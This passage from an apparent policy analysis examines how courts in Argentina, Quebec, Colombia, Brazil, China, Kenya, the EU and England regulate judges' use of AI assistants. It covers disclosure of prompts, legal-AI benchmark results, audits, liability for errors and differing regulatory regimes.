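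The prosecutors appealed. On 13 March 2026 the province's top court reversed the annulment in Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gives, not how he arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, and a judge need not account for the materials he used or rejected, because having to do so would compromise his independence. The province's AI rules bind judges, but a breach voids a judgment only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. Being unable to reconstruct how the judge wrote the ruling does not prove either. The case went back to a new panel to decide the defence's original objections.

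This turns Ferrari's argument into law, and there are good reasons for it. The annulment left the accused's objections to the evidence undecided. A clerical trace of AI use should not undo a judgment that the evidence supports, and a court can overturn an unsupported judgment on the evidence alone. But the burden of proof is a problem, because the accused has to show that AI harmed him, and the best evidence of that, the prompt and the answer, belongs to the judge and is secret.

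The prompt might also have cleared the judge. The word "re-edited" suggests he already had a version of the section and asked the chatbot to rework it. If he had written that version himself, he did much the same as Ferrari does. If the chatbot had written it too, he may have delegated the ruling on the evidence. The appeal court thought he had probably delegated it and annulled his judgment, while the top court wanted proof and refused to let anyone look for it.

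### When a court may ask for the prompts

A ruling from Quebec offers a way between the two. It concerned an arbitration, in which the parties choose a private person to decide their dispute, so no court assistant was involved. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim worth millions against a public health institution. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the losing side then showed that many of the decisions and other legal sources in his reasons did not exist. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that Judge Martin Sheehan set the award aside on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

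*You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary on the case from Administrative Law Matters, sets out the reasoning. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person make the decision himself, though clerks and colleagues may help. The invented sources were the only cases and articles this arbitrator relied on, and they were central to his legal analysis. The award might have stood if the errors had been peripheral. Sheehan also accepted that invented sources, or other signs of AI use, may justify lifting the secrecy of deliberation and requiring the decision-maker to explain how he used AI, including the prompts.

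Under that approach, the Esquel appeal court could have asked for the prompt before deciding whether to annul. The two outcomes are otherwise easier to reconcile than they look, since a decision based on nonexistent sources would probably count as concrete harm in Chubut too. Quebec adds an intermediate step that takes little effort. That step still depends on a visible sign of AI use, so a judge who tidies the text and checks the citations will never have to explain anything.

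El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that defence lawyers in a sexual offences trial in Cali, Colombia, opened the digital file before closing arguments and found a complete conviction. It had an 18-year sentence and an assessment of the evidence, and showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court overruled the regional tribunal and upheld the accused's rights to due process and an impartial trial. In what appears to be the same case, *STP21973-2025* (2025) records the judge's explanation that she was going to add the closing arguments to the draft and that a clerk had uploaded it by mistake.

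Her explanation is believable, because staff prepared drafts early long before AI existed. A conviction typed by hand before the closing arguments would raise the same doubt about her impartiality, so the timing seems to matter more than the authorship. But an assistant that writes a judgment in minutes will make early drafts much more common, and accused people will hardly ever see them. None of these four challenges began with a disclosure rule. One judge volunteered the information, and the other three cases came from a stray sentence, invented sources and a misfiled document. Such challenges mostly catch careless users and miss judges who adopt a well-written draft without thinking, since that leaves no trace.

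### Showing the parties the summary

CEPEJ's call for equal access to AI outputs would change this, but it treats all outputs alike. A summary of the file describes what the parties submitted, so they are best able to correct it. A draft judgment is much closer to the judge's private thinking, which most legal systems protect. It would make sense to give both sides the summary before the decision and to keep drafts secret unless something suggests that the judge delegated the case to the AI.

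If the tenant saw a summary that omitted her letters, she could point that out in one sentence, and the judge could correct the mistake before anyone had to appeal. This would take time, and a Brazilian judge with 56 minutes for an average case does not want two lawyers arguing over the wording of a summary. A court could limit each side to one page listing omissions and errors, and offer the procedure only when the judge relies on the summary instead of the file. If even that is too much work, the court has reason to doubt whether anyone is checking the summaries.

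### Confidential files

Parties also have an interest in what the judge types into the assistant, whatever the outcome of the case. Some case files contain medical records, bank statements or the history of a marriage. Brazil's courts are public by default, and Ferrari notes that their files routinely include such details. The National Council of Justice therefore forbids judges to put confidential documents into private or outside AI services unless the documents are anonymised at the source or protected by effective technical safeguards. The same condition applies to systems that courts buy. Confidential data may be used to train a model only if it is anonymised at the source, even if technical safeguards are in place.

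A party can rarely tell whether a judge followed the rules on using AI. In Colombia the court could check because the judge had published his exchange with ChatGPT. In Chubut, Argentina, the top court ruled that failing to anonymise data does not automatically invalidate a judgment. That is reasonable, since a new trial would not retrieve the data, but it leaves the person whose details leaked with nothing to gain from an appeal. That person needs a notice of which details were sent and where, more than a right to a different result.

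Confidentiality also limits access to outputs. Some files contain information that one side may not see, such as a company's trade secrets or the address of a woman who has left a violent husband. An assistant that summarises the whole file may include this information in the summary. A court that shares its summaries would have to generate them only from documents open to both sides, or produce a separate version for each party.

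### One side with better tools

Equality of arms used to depend mainly on lawyers, but it now also depends on software. CEPEJ lists unequal access to advanced tools among the threats to a fair trial. It suggests that courts may require parties to disclose their use of AI, and that procedural rules should punish non-disclosure and excessive reliance on unchecked output. Combined with Brazil's rule for judges, this could mean that a tenant must disclose using a chatbot for her defence, while the judge need not disclose using one to help reject it.

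Duties of this kind are also hardest on people without lawyers. A landlord's law firm can pay for a legal research tool and for someone to check its citations, while the tenant may have only a free chatbot and no way to tell a real case from an invented one. In an English family case, *D (a child) (recusal)*, a mother representing herself relied on AI that misled her. The judge absolved her of intending to mislead the court, according to the Law Society Gazette's *London court absolves mother after AI use*. He said that litigants in person are in a difficult position when they have to make legal arguments, and that AI can help them if they use it properly but is not an infallible source of law.

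An Argentine court was similarly lenient with a lawyer in Morón, near Buenos Aires, who used generative AI to write a criminal appeal and left pieces of the conversation in the filing. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that the appeal court refused to treat this alone as a ground of nullity. It considered whether the arguments were adequate and whether anyone had suffered harm, the same test that Chubut's top court applied to a judge. Using one standard for lawyers and judges is attractive, but a judge's draft, unlike a lawyer's filing, does not go to a party who can answer it.

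The tools can also narrow the gap. A tenant who would once have written two angry pages can now use a cheap general chatbot to prepare an organised defence. Frequent litigants still have the advantage of knowing the court's own system. Showing both parties the summary in each case would give the tenant the part of that knowledge that concerns her case.

### The claim to a human judge

Colombia's Constitutional Court tied its limits on AI to the right to a "natural judge", meaning one whom the law designated before the dispute arose. The court allowed AI to correct and summarise texts, but not to replace the judge's own reasoning in interpreting facts, weighing evidence, writing reasons and deciding. *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural* (Losano, 2026) discusses the ruling as an answer to whether a judge may use generative AI to write a judgment. The distinction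 between summarising and weighing evidence is hard to maintain in practice, because a summary of two witnesses' evidence has to leave things out, and choosing what to omit already involves some weighing.

Courts agree that a human must decide, but they have looked for different evidence that one did. Colombia's court considered whether the reasoning came before the use of the chatbot, Chubut's whether the judge signed the decision and gave verifiable reasons, and Quebec's whether the appointed person had really done the work. Chubut's test is the easiest to apply, but it is also the easiest to pass, since a judge who signs a good draft without reading it would satisfy it. Quebec's test comes closest to what the parties care about, but it is the most intrusive.

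Socol de la Osa and Remolina propose giving parties a right to information about AI use and a right to consent to it. The case for information is much stronger than the case for consent. In the rent dispute, the tenant is still living in the flat, so she benefits from delay. If refusing the assistant puts her case in a slower queue, she has a reason to refuse whatever she thinks of AI, and the landlord has a reason to accept. If refusal carries no delay, many parties will refuse, and the court will lose the time savings it bought the system for. A right to refuse may still be justified where the stakes are highest, such as prison or the custody of a child, and CEPEJ already wants judges to do the work themselves in those cases.

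For ordinary cases, CEPEJ recommends mandatory human review of AI-assisted decisions and a specific procedure for contesting "AI-influenced" ones. It does not specify who the reviewer should be. Review by the judge who signed the decision adds nothing to her signature. An appeal judge is better, but if she uses the same assistant, with the same summary and the same incomplete database, she will repeat the first error in the tenant's case. Where a party disputes what the assistant produced, the appeal judge should therefore go back to the original documents and search for case law by another route. This takes extra time only on the disputed points, and it does not require the first judge to reveal anything about her deliberations.

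## Testing, audit and liability for errors

An appeal corrects one judgment, but a fault in an AI court assistant can affect every case that goes through it. Courts therefore need to check the system as well as the judgments, and this is easiest before any judge has used it.

### The impact assessment

The Judiciary of Kenya's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* requires a Judicial AI Impact Assessment before the judiciary buys or approves any AI system. The assessment is a thirteen-part form that goes to a governance committee. Whoever completes it must give the likelihood and seriousness of each risk, including automation bias and undue influence on judges, and say who will deal with it. They must also state how the builder tested the system, whether litigants will receive notice, how the court would leave the supplier, and when it would switch the system off.

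To complete the form, a court has to consider its exit while it can still negotiate the terms. The form has a line for accuracy but sets no minimum, so the committee could approve a tool that gets one draft in ten wrong, as long as the error rate is recorded. The committee also oversees the judiciary's case management system, so it may assess tools that it wanted itself.

Brazil's National Council of Justice requires an impact assessment only for high-risk systems. Under its Resolution 615, these include tools that assess evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including the amount of damages. Courts should involve the bar, prosecutors and public defenders in the assessment where possible, and must publish the findings. The resolution treats tools that summarise documents, or produce text to help a judge draft a decision under her supervision, as low-risk,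 so they don't need an assessment.

An assistant for rent disputes could be low-risk or high-risk, depending on one sentence in its system prompt. If it sets out the tenant's letters and the landlord's invoice, it is low-risk. If it proposes a 20% reduction, it looks high-risk. The court that builds or buys the tool classifies it, although the national AI committee can overrule the court. The annex also counts preparatory tasks for high-risk activities as low-risk, which would let a court classify almost any draft as low-risk by calling it preparation. South Korea's dispute over whether a 2022 privacy study covers a platform ordered in 2025 raises a similar question of when a court owes the public a new assessment.

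### What LawBench measures

An accuracy figure depends heavily on what the test rewards. *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 language models on 20 tasks in Chinese law. Some tasks test memory, such as reciting an article of a statute from its number. Others test understanding, such as finding the points in dispute, or application, such as predicting the charge. GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, averaged 52 out of 100. The table compares it with Qwen-Chat, a small open-weight model that averaged 37.

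| Task | What the model receives | What earns marks | GPT-4 | Qwen-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the prison term | Facts, charge and article number | Closeness to the real sentence | 82.6 | 76.7 |
| Calculate the sum involved in a crime | Facts | The exact sum | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| Predict which articles apply | Facts | The exact article numbers | 52.5 | 44.6 |
| Recite an article | Its number | Overlap with the official wording | 15.4 | 18.5 |

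The sentencing task is much easier than it sounds because most of the legal work is already done. The model is given the charge and the article number, and the article sets the range of sentences. A close prediction also earns most of the marks. A model that predicts fourteen months instead of twelve does well, while one that cites Article 266 of the Criminal Law (fraud) instead of Article 264 (theft) gets no marks. Qwen-Chat's result supports this explanation, since it did badly at most tasks but came within six points of GPT-4 on sentences.

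Thefts of similar sums also get similar sentences, but article numbers, like the page numbers of court decisions, follow no pattern, so the model has to memorize them. A judge needs these skills in the opposite order to the test, because she has to find the right article before considering the sentence.

Fei and colleagues also tried giving the models the full text of the relevant article. Most did no better at predicting sentences, and GPT-4's score fell from 82.6 to 81.9. They concluded that the models could not make good use of the text. The text may also have added little once the model had the charge and the article number. In the later Thai tests, most models did better with a search tool, which suggests that retrieval works better when the model has to find the law.

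The Chinese legal model Fuzi-Mingcha scored 97.6 on reading comprehension, where no other model reached 65. The researchers suspect that its training data included the test questions. A court testing its own assistant can avoid this problem by using closed cases that it never published.

### Where newer models stand

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested models in *ChJGBench* on a task closer to a court assistant's real work. They gave nine models the background and findings of fact from 3,462 Chinese judgments and asked them to write the reasoning and the outcome. They scored citations with F1, which falls when a model cites a wrong article or leaves out a right one. If the court and the model each cite five articles and three match, the score is 0.6.

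Gemini 3 Pro, the best model overall, scored 0.97 for naming the right criminal charge, but its citations scored 0.75 in criminal cases, 0.60 in civil cases and 0.58 in administrative ones. On civil citations, GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 and Qwen3-Max 0.22. The LawBench pattern therefore still holds after three years of large improvements in models, at least when they work without a legal database.

Part of the civil shortfall may come from the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, partway through the 2019 to 2024 period the judgments cover. A model that identifies the right rule but cites it from the wrong statute scores zero, and the same citation would be an error in a real judgment.

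The amounts were less accurate than the charges. For civil payments, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76, which is what a model would get for ordering about 6,100 instead of 8,000. That score is an average, so it could also come from many exact answers and a few that were far off. All these scores probably overstate the models' accuracy in one respect, because the models started from facts that a judge had already settled. In the rent dispute, the assistant would have to work from a file in which the parties disagree about the heating.

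The pattern also holds outside mainland China. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on Taiwanese criminal judgments and found them reasonably good at getting the type of verdict and the sentence right but poor at citing the exact articles of law. The best models passed the lawyers' examination, which 11% of candidates pass, but not the one for judges and prosecutors, which 1% to 2% pass.

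Newer models have improved unevenly. *DLawBench* (2026) tests them as advisers who question a client over several turns. On Chinese law, GPT-5.5 came first, scoring 0.90 for covering the facts and 0.61 for resolving the problem, compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4 on the second measure. As the Thai results showed, the strongest models of late 2026 have largely stopped inventing statutes, but choosing the right article among real ones is a separate skill. The scores in Hu's test may understate what a current assistant would do, because courts can now buy better models than the ones it tested.

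None of this gives an accuracy figure for Faxin, which has no public LawBench score, and Sprick could not establish how its developers tested it. For Shenzhen's assistant, there is an expert opinion but no error rate. In Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), a report on the system's first 600,000 cases, the law professor Liu Zhuang says that the risk of factual errors is already extremely low. Liu, who has studied the system since its early stages, notes that Chinese judgments rest on statutes and that the assistant retrieves these from an official database. This is a good reason to expect few invented statutory articles, but much weaker evidence that the assistant picks the right one.

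A court could measure the error rate by checking a random sample of drafts and publishing the result, but the sample has to be large. If reviewers read 300 drafts and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. In a court with 10,000 rent cases a year, that could still mean up to 100 bad drafts. The reviewers should also count the errors that remain after the judge's corrections, because those are the ones that affect the parties. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and judges catch four in five, 1% of judgments will still contain one.

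### From clerical tasks to drafts

CEPEJ advises courts to introduce generative AI in stages and evaluate each stage. The preparatory phase covers training, safety rules and an oversight committee. In the first phase, the system extracts names, dates and amounts from documents, transcribes hearings and answers simple questions from the public. The second phase adds hearing minutes, routine orders and links between one side's arguments and the other's replies. CEPEJ says courts should then compare work done with and without the tool and check whether it biases decisions.

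The third phase covers the core of judging and begins with case-law research and summaries. The system may propose drafts that apply case law only in the last step, and only in highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. Each step needs its own approval, good results from the earlier phases and a defined way to reverse it. The pilots should involve payment orders, small claims, standard fines and similar cases that courts decide on documents alone. An uncontested claim for unpaid rent would qualify, but a tenant's dispute about heating probably would not if the judge had to hear witnesses.

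Shenzhen moved faster, taking about a year from the start of the project to have an assistant that drafts the reasoning of judgments. The assistant began with civil and commercial cases and now also covers criminal and administrative ones. Yicai reports that the Supreme People's Court has built the system into its national platform and that 23 courts are trying it before general use. The trial is a sensible step, but it will show whether the tool improves decisions only if somebody compares those courts with others.

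Shenzhen's experience also shows a problem with starting on simple cases, as CEPEJ would. Liu told Yicai that judges who handle small loans had little interest in the assistant because their cases rarely need complex reasoning. A pilot on such cases would be safe, but it could show little benefit and reveal little about how the tool handles a contested case. Courts may need a second pilot on harder cases, in which judges decide before seeing the tool's drafts and the drafts are not used in the parties' actual judgments.

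CEPEJ also says that courts should remain able to return to their earlier systems if AI does not objectively improve the service. A court can do this only if it recorded its error rate, speed and costs before the change. Even if its contract lets it switch back, it also needs clerks who can still do the work.

### Brazil's register and audits

Brazil's National Council of Justice keeps a register of court AI tools, called Sinapses, so that somebody outside each project knows the tool exists. Courts must register each system's purpose and origin, before development begins if it is high-risk and before it goes into service if it is low-risk. The council publishes a plain-language list of the tools and their risk levels. Courts can withhold source code if a licence forbids sharing it, but they must then name the models and databases and their suppliers.

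The resolution requires regular audits and continuous monitoring for high-risk systems, but only periodic review for low-risk ones. A tool's classification therefore determines how much scrutiny it gets both before launch and while it is in use. An assistant registered as a drafting aid may never get a full audit, even if judges come to rely on it in thousands of cases. The national committee could correct this by checking the usage logs and reclassifying tools to match what judges do with them.

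Auditors also need the material that the model learned from. Courts must keep a copy of each dataset used to build an important version of a model. If long-term storage is impractical, they may delete the dataset, but no sooner than a year after replacing it. A tenant's appeal could easily last longer than that. The court would then still have her judgment and perhaps the log, but it could not test whether judgments missing from the dataset had skewed the draft.

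Courts must also report publicly what each system cost, what it was meant to achieve and what it achieved, and show that they have disclosed its performance and risk of errors. This is a stronger duty than most courts face. A court could still meet the disclosure requirement with a general warning that the tool makes mistakes, so the council would do better to require an error rate and the size of the sample used to measure it.

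The court must report any incident that harms the system's operation, data security or the delivery of services within 72 hours of discovering it. It must tell the national committee what happened, why, and what it has done in response. A server failure clearly counts, but a summary that omitted the tenant's letters may not, because the system was working normally when it left them out. Kenya's policy is broader on this point, since it requires the judiciary to log and investigate all incidents, from system errors to ethical breaches, and to keep a register of risks.

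### Two rulings withdrawn in 2025

In two American cases, lawyers in the suits caught errors without any of these checks. In July 2025 the federal judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' suit against CorMedix, a New Jersey drug company, after the company's lawyers wrote that the opinion contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. In the same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers had pointed out that the order named parties who were not in the suit and quoted words that were not in the law.

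Neither judge mentioned AI until October, after Senator Charles Grassley had asked about it. In letters that Grassley published, Neals said his intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said his clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service. Both said the rulings had gone out before the usual checks. Neals put his ban on AI into writing, and Wingate ordered a second clerk to review every draft.

The appeals court later removed Wingate from the Mississippi case. The plaintiffs, who had not written the faulty orders, had to start again before a new judge.

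In both cases the losing side's lawyers did the checking that the judge's office had skipped, and their clients paid for it. A state attorney general and a listed company can afford to look up every citation, and losing gave them a strong motive to do so. A tenant without a lawyer would probably have accepted the judgment. The tools were general chatbots that the staff had chosen, so no court register listed them and no court log recorded the prompts. If a false quotation counts as an incident, a rule like Brazil's would have required a report within days of the discovery, rather than three months later, after a senator's letter.

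### Who answers for the error

Judges are responsible for their decisions almost everywhere, but the rules differ on who else is. Brazil's Resolution 615 makes judges fully responsible when they use a private subscription, and its article on tools that courts procure repeats the rule almost word for word. Ferrari's reading that the rule applies only to private subscriptions is therefore too narrow. The rule may not cover tools that a court's own programmers build, but many of those presumably run on a model that the court has procured.

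A Brazilian judge who chooses the court's tool gains little legal protection, but the tool is safer because the court has to vet the supplier and protect the data. The resolution does not settle who compensates a party for a loss. It is an administrative act of the judiciary, not a statute, so the general law governs that question.

Chinese policy assigns responsibility for errors only to the judge. Yicai quotes the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions, under which AI results are only a reference and whoever decides the case bears judicial responsibility. An earlier opinion gives judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of the cases they handle.

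CEPEJ says judges should keep exclusive responsibility for judicial decisions, while the state should pay for harm caused by judicial errors or failures of generative AI and may not use the technology's complexity as an excuse. This is the fairest of the three arrangements for the losing party, who can claim against a body with money and need not prove that the judge was careless. But CEPEJ ties the state's duty to existing principles of government liability, and many countries compensate people for judicial mistakes only in narrow circumstances. A ministry might then argue that the judge caused the error by signing the draft, which would make the claim subject to those limits.

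### Responsibility for a system someone else built

The case for holding the judge responsible is strong. She is the only person who knows both the file and the draft, and a clear duty gives her a reason to read them. If she could blame the software, the parties would have to argue with a ministry, a contractor and a model company about which of them had decided their case. Under a slogan of China's judicial reforms, those who hear a case should decide it and those who decide it should answer for it.

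The slogan assumes that the judge can see what shaped her decision. Shenzhen's court assigned eleven judges to develop its assistant full-time, and they could influence what it does. A judge in one of the 23 trial courts receives the finished product. She can refuse a draft, but she cannot inspect the training data or, in many systems, read the system prompt. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on the kind of fault.

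| Fault in the rent case | Could the judge find it? | Who could best prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The draft cites an invented case | Yes, by looking it up | The judge |
| The summary omits the tenant's letters | Yes, if she has time to read the file | The judge, and the court that sets her caseload |
| The prompt makes the wrong side prove the condition of the flat | Perhaps, if she knows the rule well | Whoever wrote or approved the prompt |
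| The database lacks 400 judgments that tenants won | No | Whoever keeps the database |
| A new version of the model proposes smaller reductions | No | The supplier, and the court that accepted the update |

It seems fair to hold a judge responsible for a fault that a careful colleague would have found in the time available. That covers false citations, including the American ones, and most omissions. It is less fair when time is short, since a judge with 56 minutes for a file that takes 72 minutes to read cannot check everything. Blaming the judge for a skewed database or an unannounced update would punish someone who could not have done anything about it, and would leave those who could have prevented the fault with no reason to look for it.

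Holding the judge responsible also does little for the parties when the same fault recurs across many cases. Suppose a default figure in the assistant costs each tenant an average of 225, and 4,000 cases go through before anyone notices. The tenants have lost 900,000 in total, but hardly any would appeal over 225, and no single judge could find the other cases or repay the money. The body that runs the assistant could use the usage log to trace every affected judgment, tell the tenants and offer them a review. It could then recover the cost from the supplier if the contract allows and if it had kept the version of the model and the prompt that produced the drafts.

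## How the rules differ between jurisdictions

The rules in each jurisdiction determine whether the body that runs a court assistant must trace the judgments the assistant affected, and in several countries that body wrote the rules itself. Brazil, China and Kenya regulate court AI mainly through orders from the judiciary to its own judges and staff. The European Union relies on product law, which also binds the companies that supply the tools. International bodies and the English judiciary mostly give advice.

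### Rules that courts write for themselves

Brazil's National Council of Justice made Resolution 615 under its own authority, without a vote in Congress. The resolution binds every court that the council oversees, which leaves out the Supreme Court. It took effect in July 2025, and courts had until March 2026 to bring existing projects into line. Besides its high-risk and low-risk classes, it has a class of excessive risk, which courts may neither develop nor use:

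- tools whose data or results a person cannot review or change
- tools that assess personal traits to predict crime or reoffending, as a justification for a judicial decision
- tools that rank people by behaviour, social status or traits to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are
- tools that recognise emotions from biometric data

Another clause, which affects far more courts, bars judges and courts from using private or outside language models for high-risk purposes, including calculating damages. Read literally, it lets a court use a company's model to summarise the file in a rent dispute and help with drafting, but not to calculate damages for three months of inadequate heating. Few courts have their own language model, so many have a strong reason to classify their assistant as low-risk.

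The council's national AI committee can reclassify a tool, order an audit and set a deadline for correcting a breach. The bar and the prosecution service can petition it to investigate suspected violations of rights. The committee cannot punish anyone, but it can report a breach to an authority with the power to do so. The council disciplines judges, and has censured one for ignoring its protocol on gender.

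China's main instrument, the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is a judicial policy that applies to courts nationwide. It has no risk classes, but it prohibits technology that breaks the law or endangers national security, and the court also rules out AI making decisions in place of a judge. The policy's most concrete demand is that courts develop AI. China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022) reports that courts had three years to develop a competent system, with support for the whole judicial process to follow by 2030. None of the other instruments compared here requires courts to have AI.

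The top court has since sounded more cautious. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that work on AI-assisted trials must proceed steadily and prudently, that AI must remain assistive and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. The 2022 policy already limited AI to an assistive role, so the speech changed the emphasis more than the rule. The court is unlikely to retreat from AI because caseloads are growing faster than completions. According to a draft text of Zhang's report, Chinese courts handled 10.8% more cases in 2025 than the year before but completed only 8.9% more.

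Shenzhen's courts have added rules for AI agents, which are programs that plan a task, choose tools and carry out the steps on their own. The *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, published by the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, prohibit delegating judicial decisions or approvals to an agent, giving it data that has not been cleaned, anonymised and reviewed, letting it use uncertified components, and switching off safety controls such as audit trails. The institute describes the guidelines as a reference for courts, so they bind nobody outside Shenzhen and carry no penalty.

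The court that runs the Shenzhen assistant helped write this list. The Chinese text of the guidelines, dated May 2026, lists two drafters, including Liu Zhuang, the law professor who told Yicai that the assistant's risk of factual errors was already extremely low. Someone who knows the system well can write better rules for it, but an outsider would be more likely to ask who certifies the components.

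Kenya's judiciary adopted an AI policy in June 2026. The policy binds judges, magistrates, staff and suppliers, and the judiciary's AI committee must approve every system. High-risk tools, which help interpret law, review evidence or predict outcomes, also need formal authorisation from the Judicial Service Commission or the chief registrar. Scheduling and anonymisation tools are medium-risk, and supervisors must check their accuracy every quarter. Office analytics and workflow automation are low-risk.

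Kenya's bans are among the strictest anywhere. Nobody may give case files to a third-party tool, or use one to draft a judgment or predict the outcome of a pending case. The policy defines third-party tools as those that outside vendors develop and operate on external platforms, applications or cloud systems. That definition seems to cover Copilot even if the judiciary holds a licence for it. If so, an assistant that drafts judgments would have to run on the judiciary's own systems, yet the policy also explains at length how to vet suppliers. The practice directions promised in the policy could clarify this.

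India's High Court of Kerala issued an AI policy in July 2025 for the state's district judges, their staff, interns and law clerks. They may use only approved AI tools and must record each use. They may not use AI to reach findings, grant relief or decide a case. A breach can lead to disciplinary action, which is the clearest sanction in any of these instruments. The policy does not cover the High Court's own judges. The research centre of India's Supreme Court published a white paper on AI in November 2025, but the paper only makes recommendations.

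Judges have a good reason to write these rules themselves, because a government that could approve or forbid their tools could pressure the judges. But self-regulation lets the same people order a tool, classify it and decide whether it broke the rules. China's top court, for example, owns Faxin and writes the policy that governs it. Brazil separates the roles better, since courts build the tools and the council supervises them.

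### A product law that reaches suppliers

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and then market it or put it into service under their own name. Deployers, who use the system in their work, have lighter duties. A justice ministry that builds its own assistant can be both a provider and a deployer. The Act's high-risk class includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts.

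The EU's rules for that class were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the new date for court tools. An assistant already in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that launches an assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. That period may be shorter, because courts often replace their base models and a new one could count as a significant change.

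Once the rules apply, providers must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. The deployer would have to tell the tenant in the rent dispute about the assistant, but might not have to tell a landlord that is a company, because the duty covers only natural persons.

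The supervisor for court tools must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. Supervision may not affect judges' independence or interfere with courts' judicial work, according to the Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The supervisor could presumably demand a supplier's test results but not a judge's prompts in a pending case. The July amendments also let national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the supervisor. A discrimination watchdog could use that power to see how a company tested its assistant on different groups of litigants.

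No judicial council has power comparable to the EU's over a company that is not its contractor. Brazil's council can tell courts to stop using a model or to end a contract, but it cannot fine the model's maker. The weakness of the EU approach is that it regulates the product but largely not how judges use it. A company can meet every requirement and still sell its assistant to a court where judges sign drafts without reading them.

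### The same rent assistant in Brazil and the EU

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for comment on 19 May 2026, explain which AI systems used in courts count as high-risk. They interpret the law and are not themselves law, but they show how differently the EU and Brazil treat the same software.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant that reads the rent file, finds the law and drafts a judgment is high-risk even if a judge reviews its work. The Commission reasons that human oversight is a duty of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot also use it to avoid that classification. In Brazil, the judge's supervision is part of what makes the drafting tool low-risk. The Commission's approach seems better for courts. A judge signs every judgment anyway, so a test based on supervision puts nearly every drafting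 tool in the lower-risk class, however much it influences the result.

Brazil and the Commission also classify tools that find case law differently. Brazil treats a tool that identifies relevant precedents as low-risk if it only supports the judge. The Commission does not treat keyword search as high-risk, but it does include a tool that analyses the tenant's facts and selects the precedents that fit them. Brazil also treats summaries as low-risk, while the Commission would probably treat a summary of the rent file as high-risk if the assistant chose which arguments mattered.

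The two jurisdictions largely agree about help with finished work. Ferrari's use of AI to correct her grammar would be low-risk in both. The Commission also exempts a tool that compares the judge's draft with the file and lists facts the draft does not address, as long as the tool does not suggest a conclusion. Such a tool could show that the draft ignores the tenant's letters, so the exemption favours one of the more useful safeguards.

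Both regimes also exempt preparatory tasks, but the Commission limits the exemption by assessing the system as a whole. In its example, an assistant for repetitive claims extracts the facts, finds similar cases and proposes wording for the decision. Extracting the facts could be exempt by itself, but the three functions together are high-risk. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the rules by splitting one assistant into modules that look harmless separately.

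The Commission's high-risk examples include tools that draft decisions on small claims and undisputed debts, which are close to the cases CEPEJ recommends for pilots. EU courts can still run those pilots, but they will pay the full cost of compliance for cases in which an AI assistant may help least, as Shenzhen's judges found with small loans.

The EU AI Act may also favour general tools over those built for courts. A tool's risk class depends on the purpose its provider intends, and the maker of a general office assistant may not intend it for judging. A customised court assistant, which CEPEJ prefers, would then be subject to more duties than ChatGPT or Copilot. The Act partly closes this gap by treating anyone who adapts a general system to a high-risk purpose as its provider. This rule would cover a ministry that gave judges Copilot to draft judgments, but it is much harder to apply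 to one judge who pastes a file into a chatbot.

### Advice without sanctions

CEPEJ adopted its guidelines in December 2025 for justice authorities and legal professionals in the Council of Europe's member states. The guidelines refer readers to the EU's risk classes instead of setting their own. They advise against using generative AI to assess evidence at trial, to decide cases that need a new interpretation of the law, or to review whether a law complies with the constitution or a treaty. They also advise against its use where judges must develop the meaning of recent legislation. This last warning could apply to the rent dispute if the case depended on the section that Parliament rewrote in 2025.

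No body checks whether courts follow CEPEJ's guidelines. CEPEJ wants states to regulate parties' use of hidden instructions and fabricated evidence "both procedurally and criminally". It asks for no comparable measures against a ministry that ignores the guidelines, although it wants the state to pay for the resulting harm.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published its guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. They set out 15 principles, including human oversight and the protection of human rights, for individual judges and the organisations that run courts. The guidelines are not specific to any country and carry no sanctions. They are probably most useful as a starting text for a judiciary that has no rules yet.

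In England and Wales, judges wrote both the guidance and the position statement. The guidance covers judges, tribunal members and their support staff. It describes summarising as potentially useful but advises against using AI for research that the judge cannot verify. The October 2026 position statement is firmer because it limits judges to approved tools, but it sets no penalty. A judge who broke it would presumably face the ordinary conduct process.

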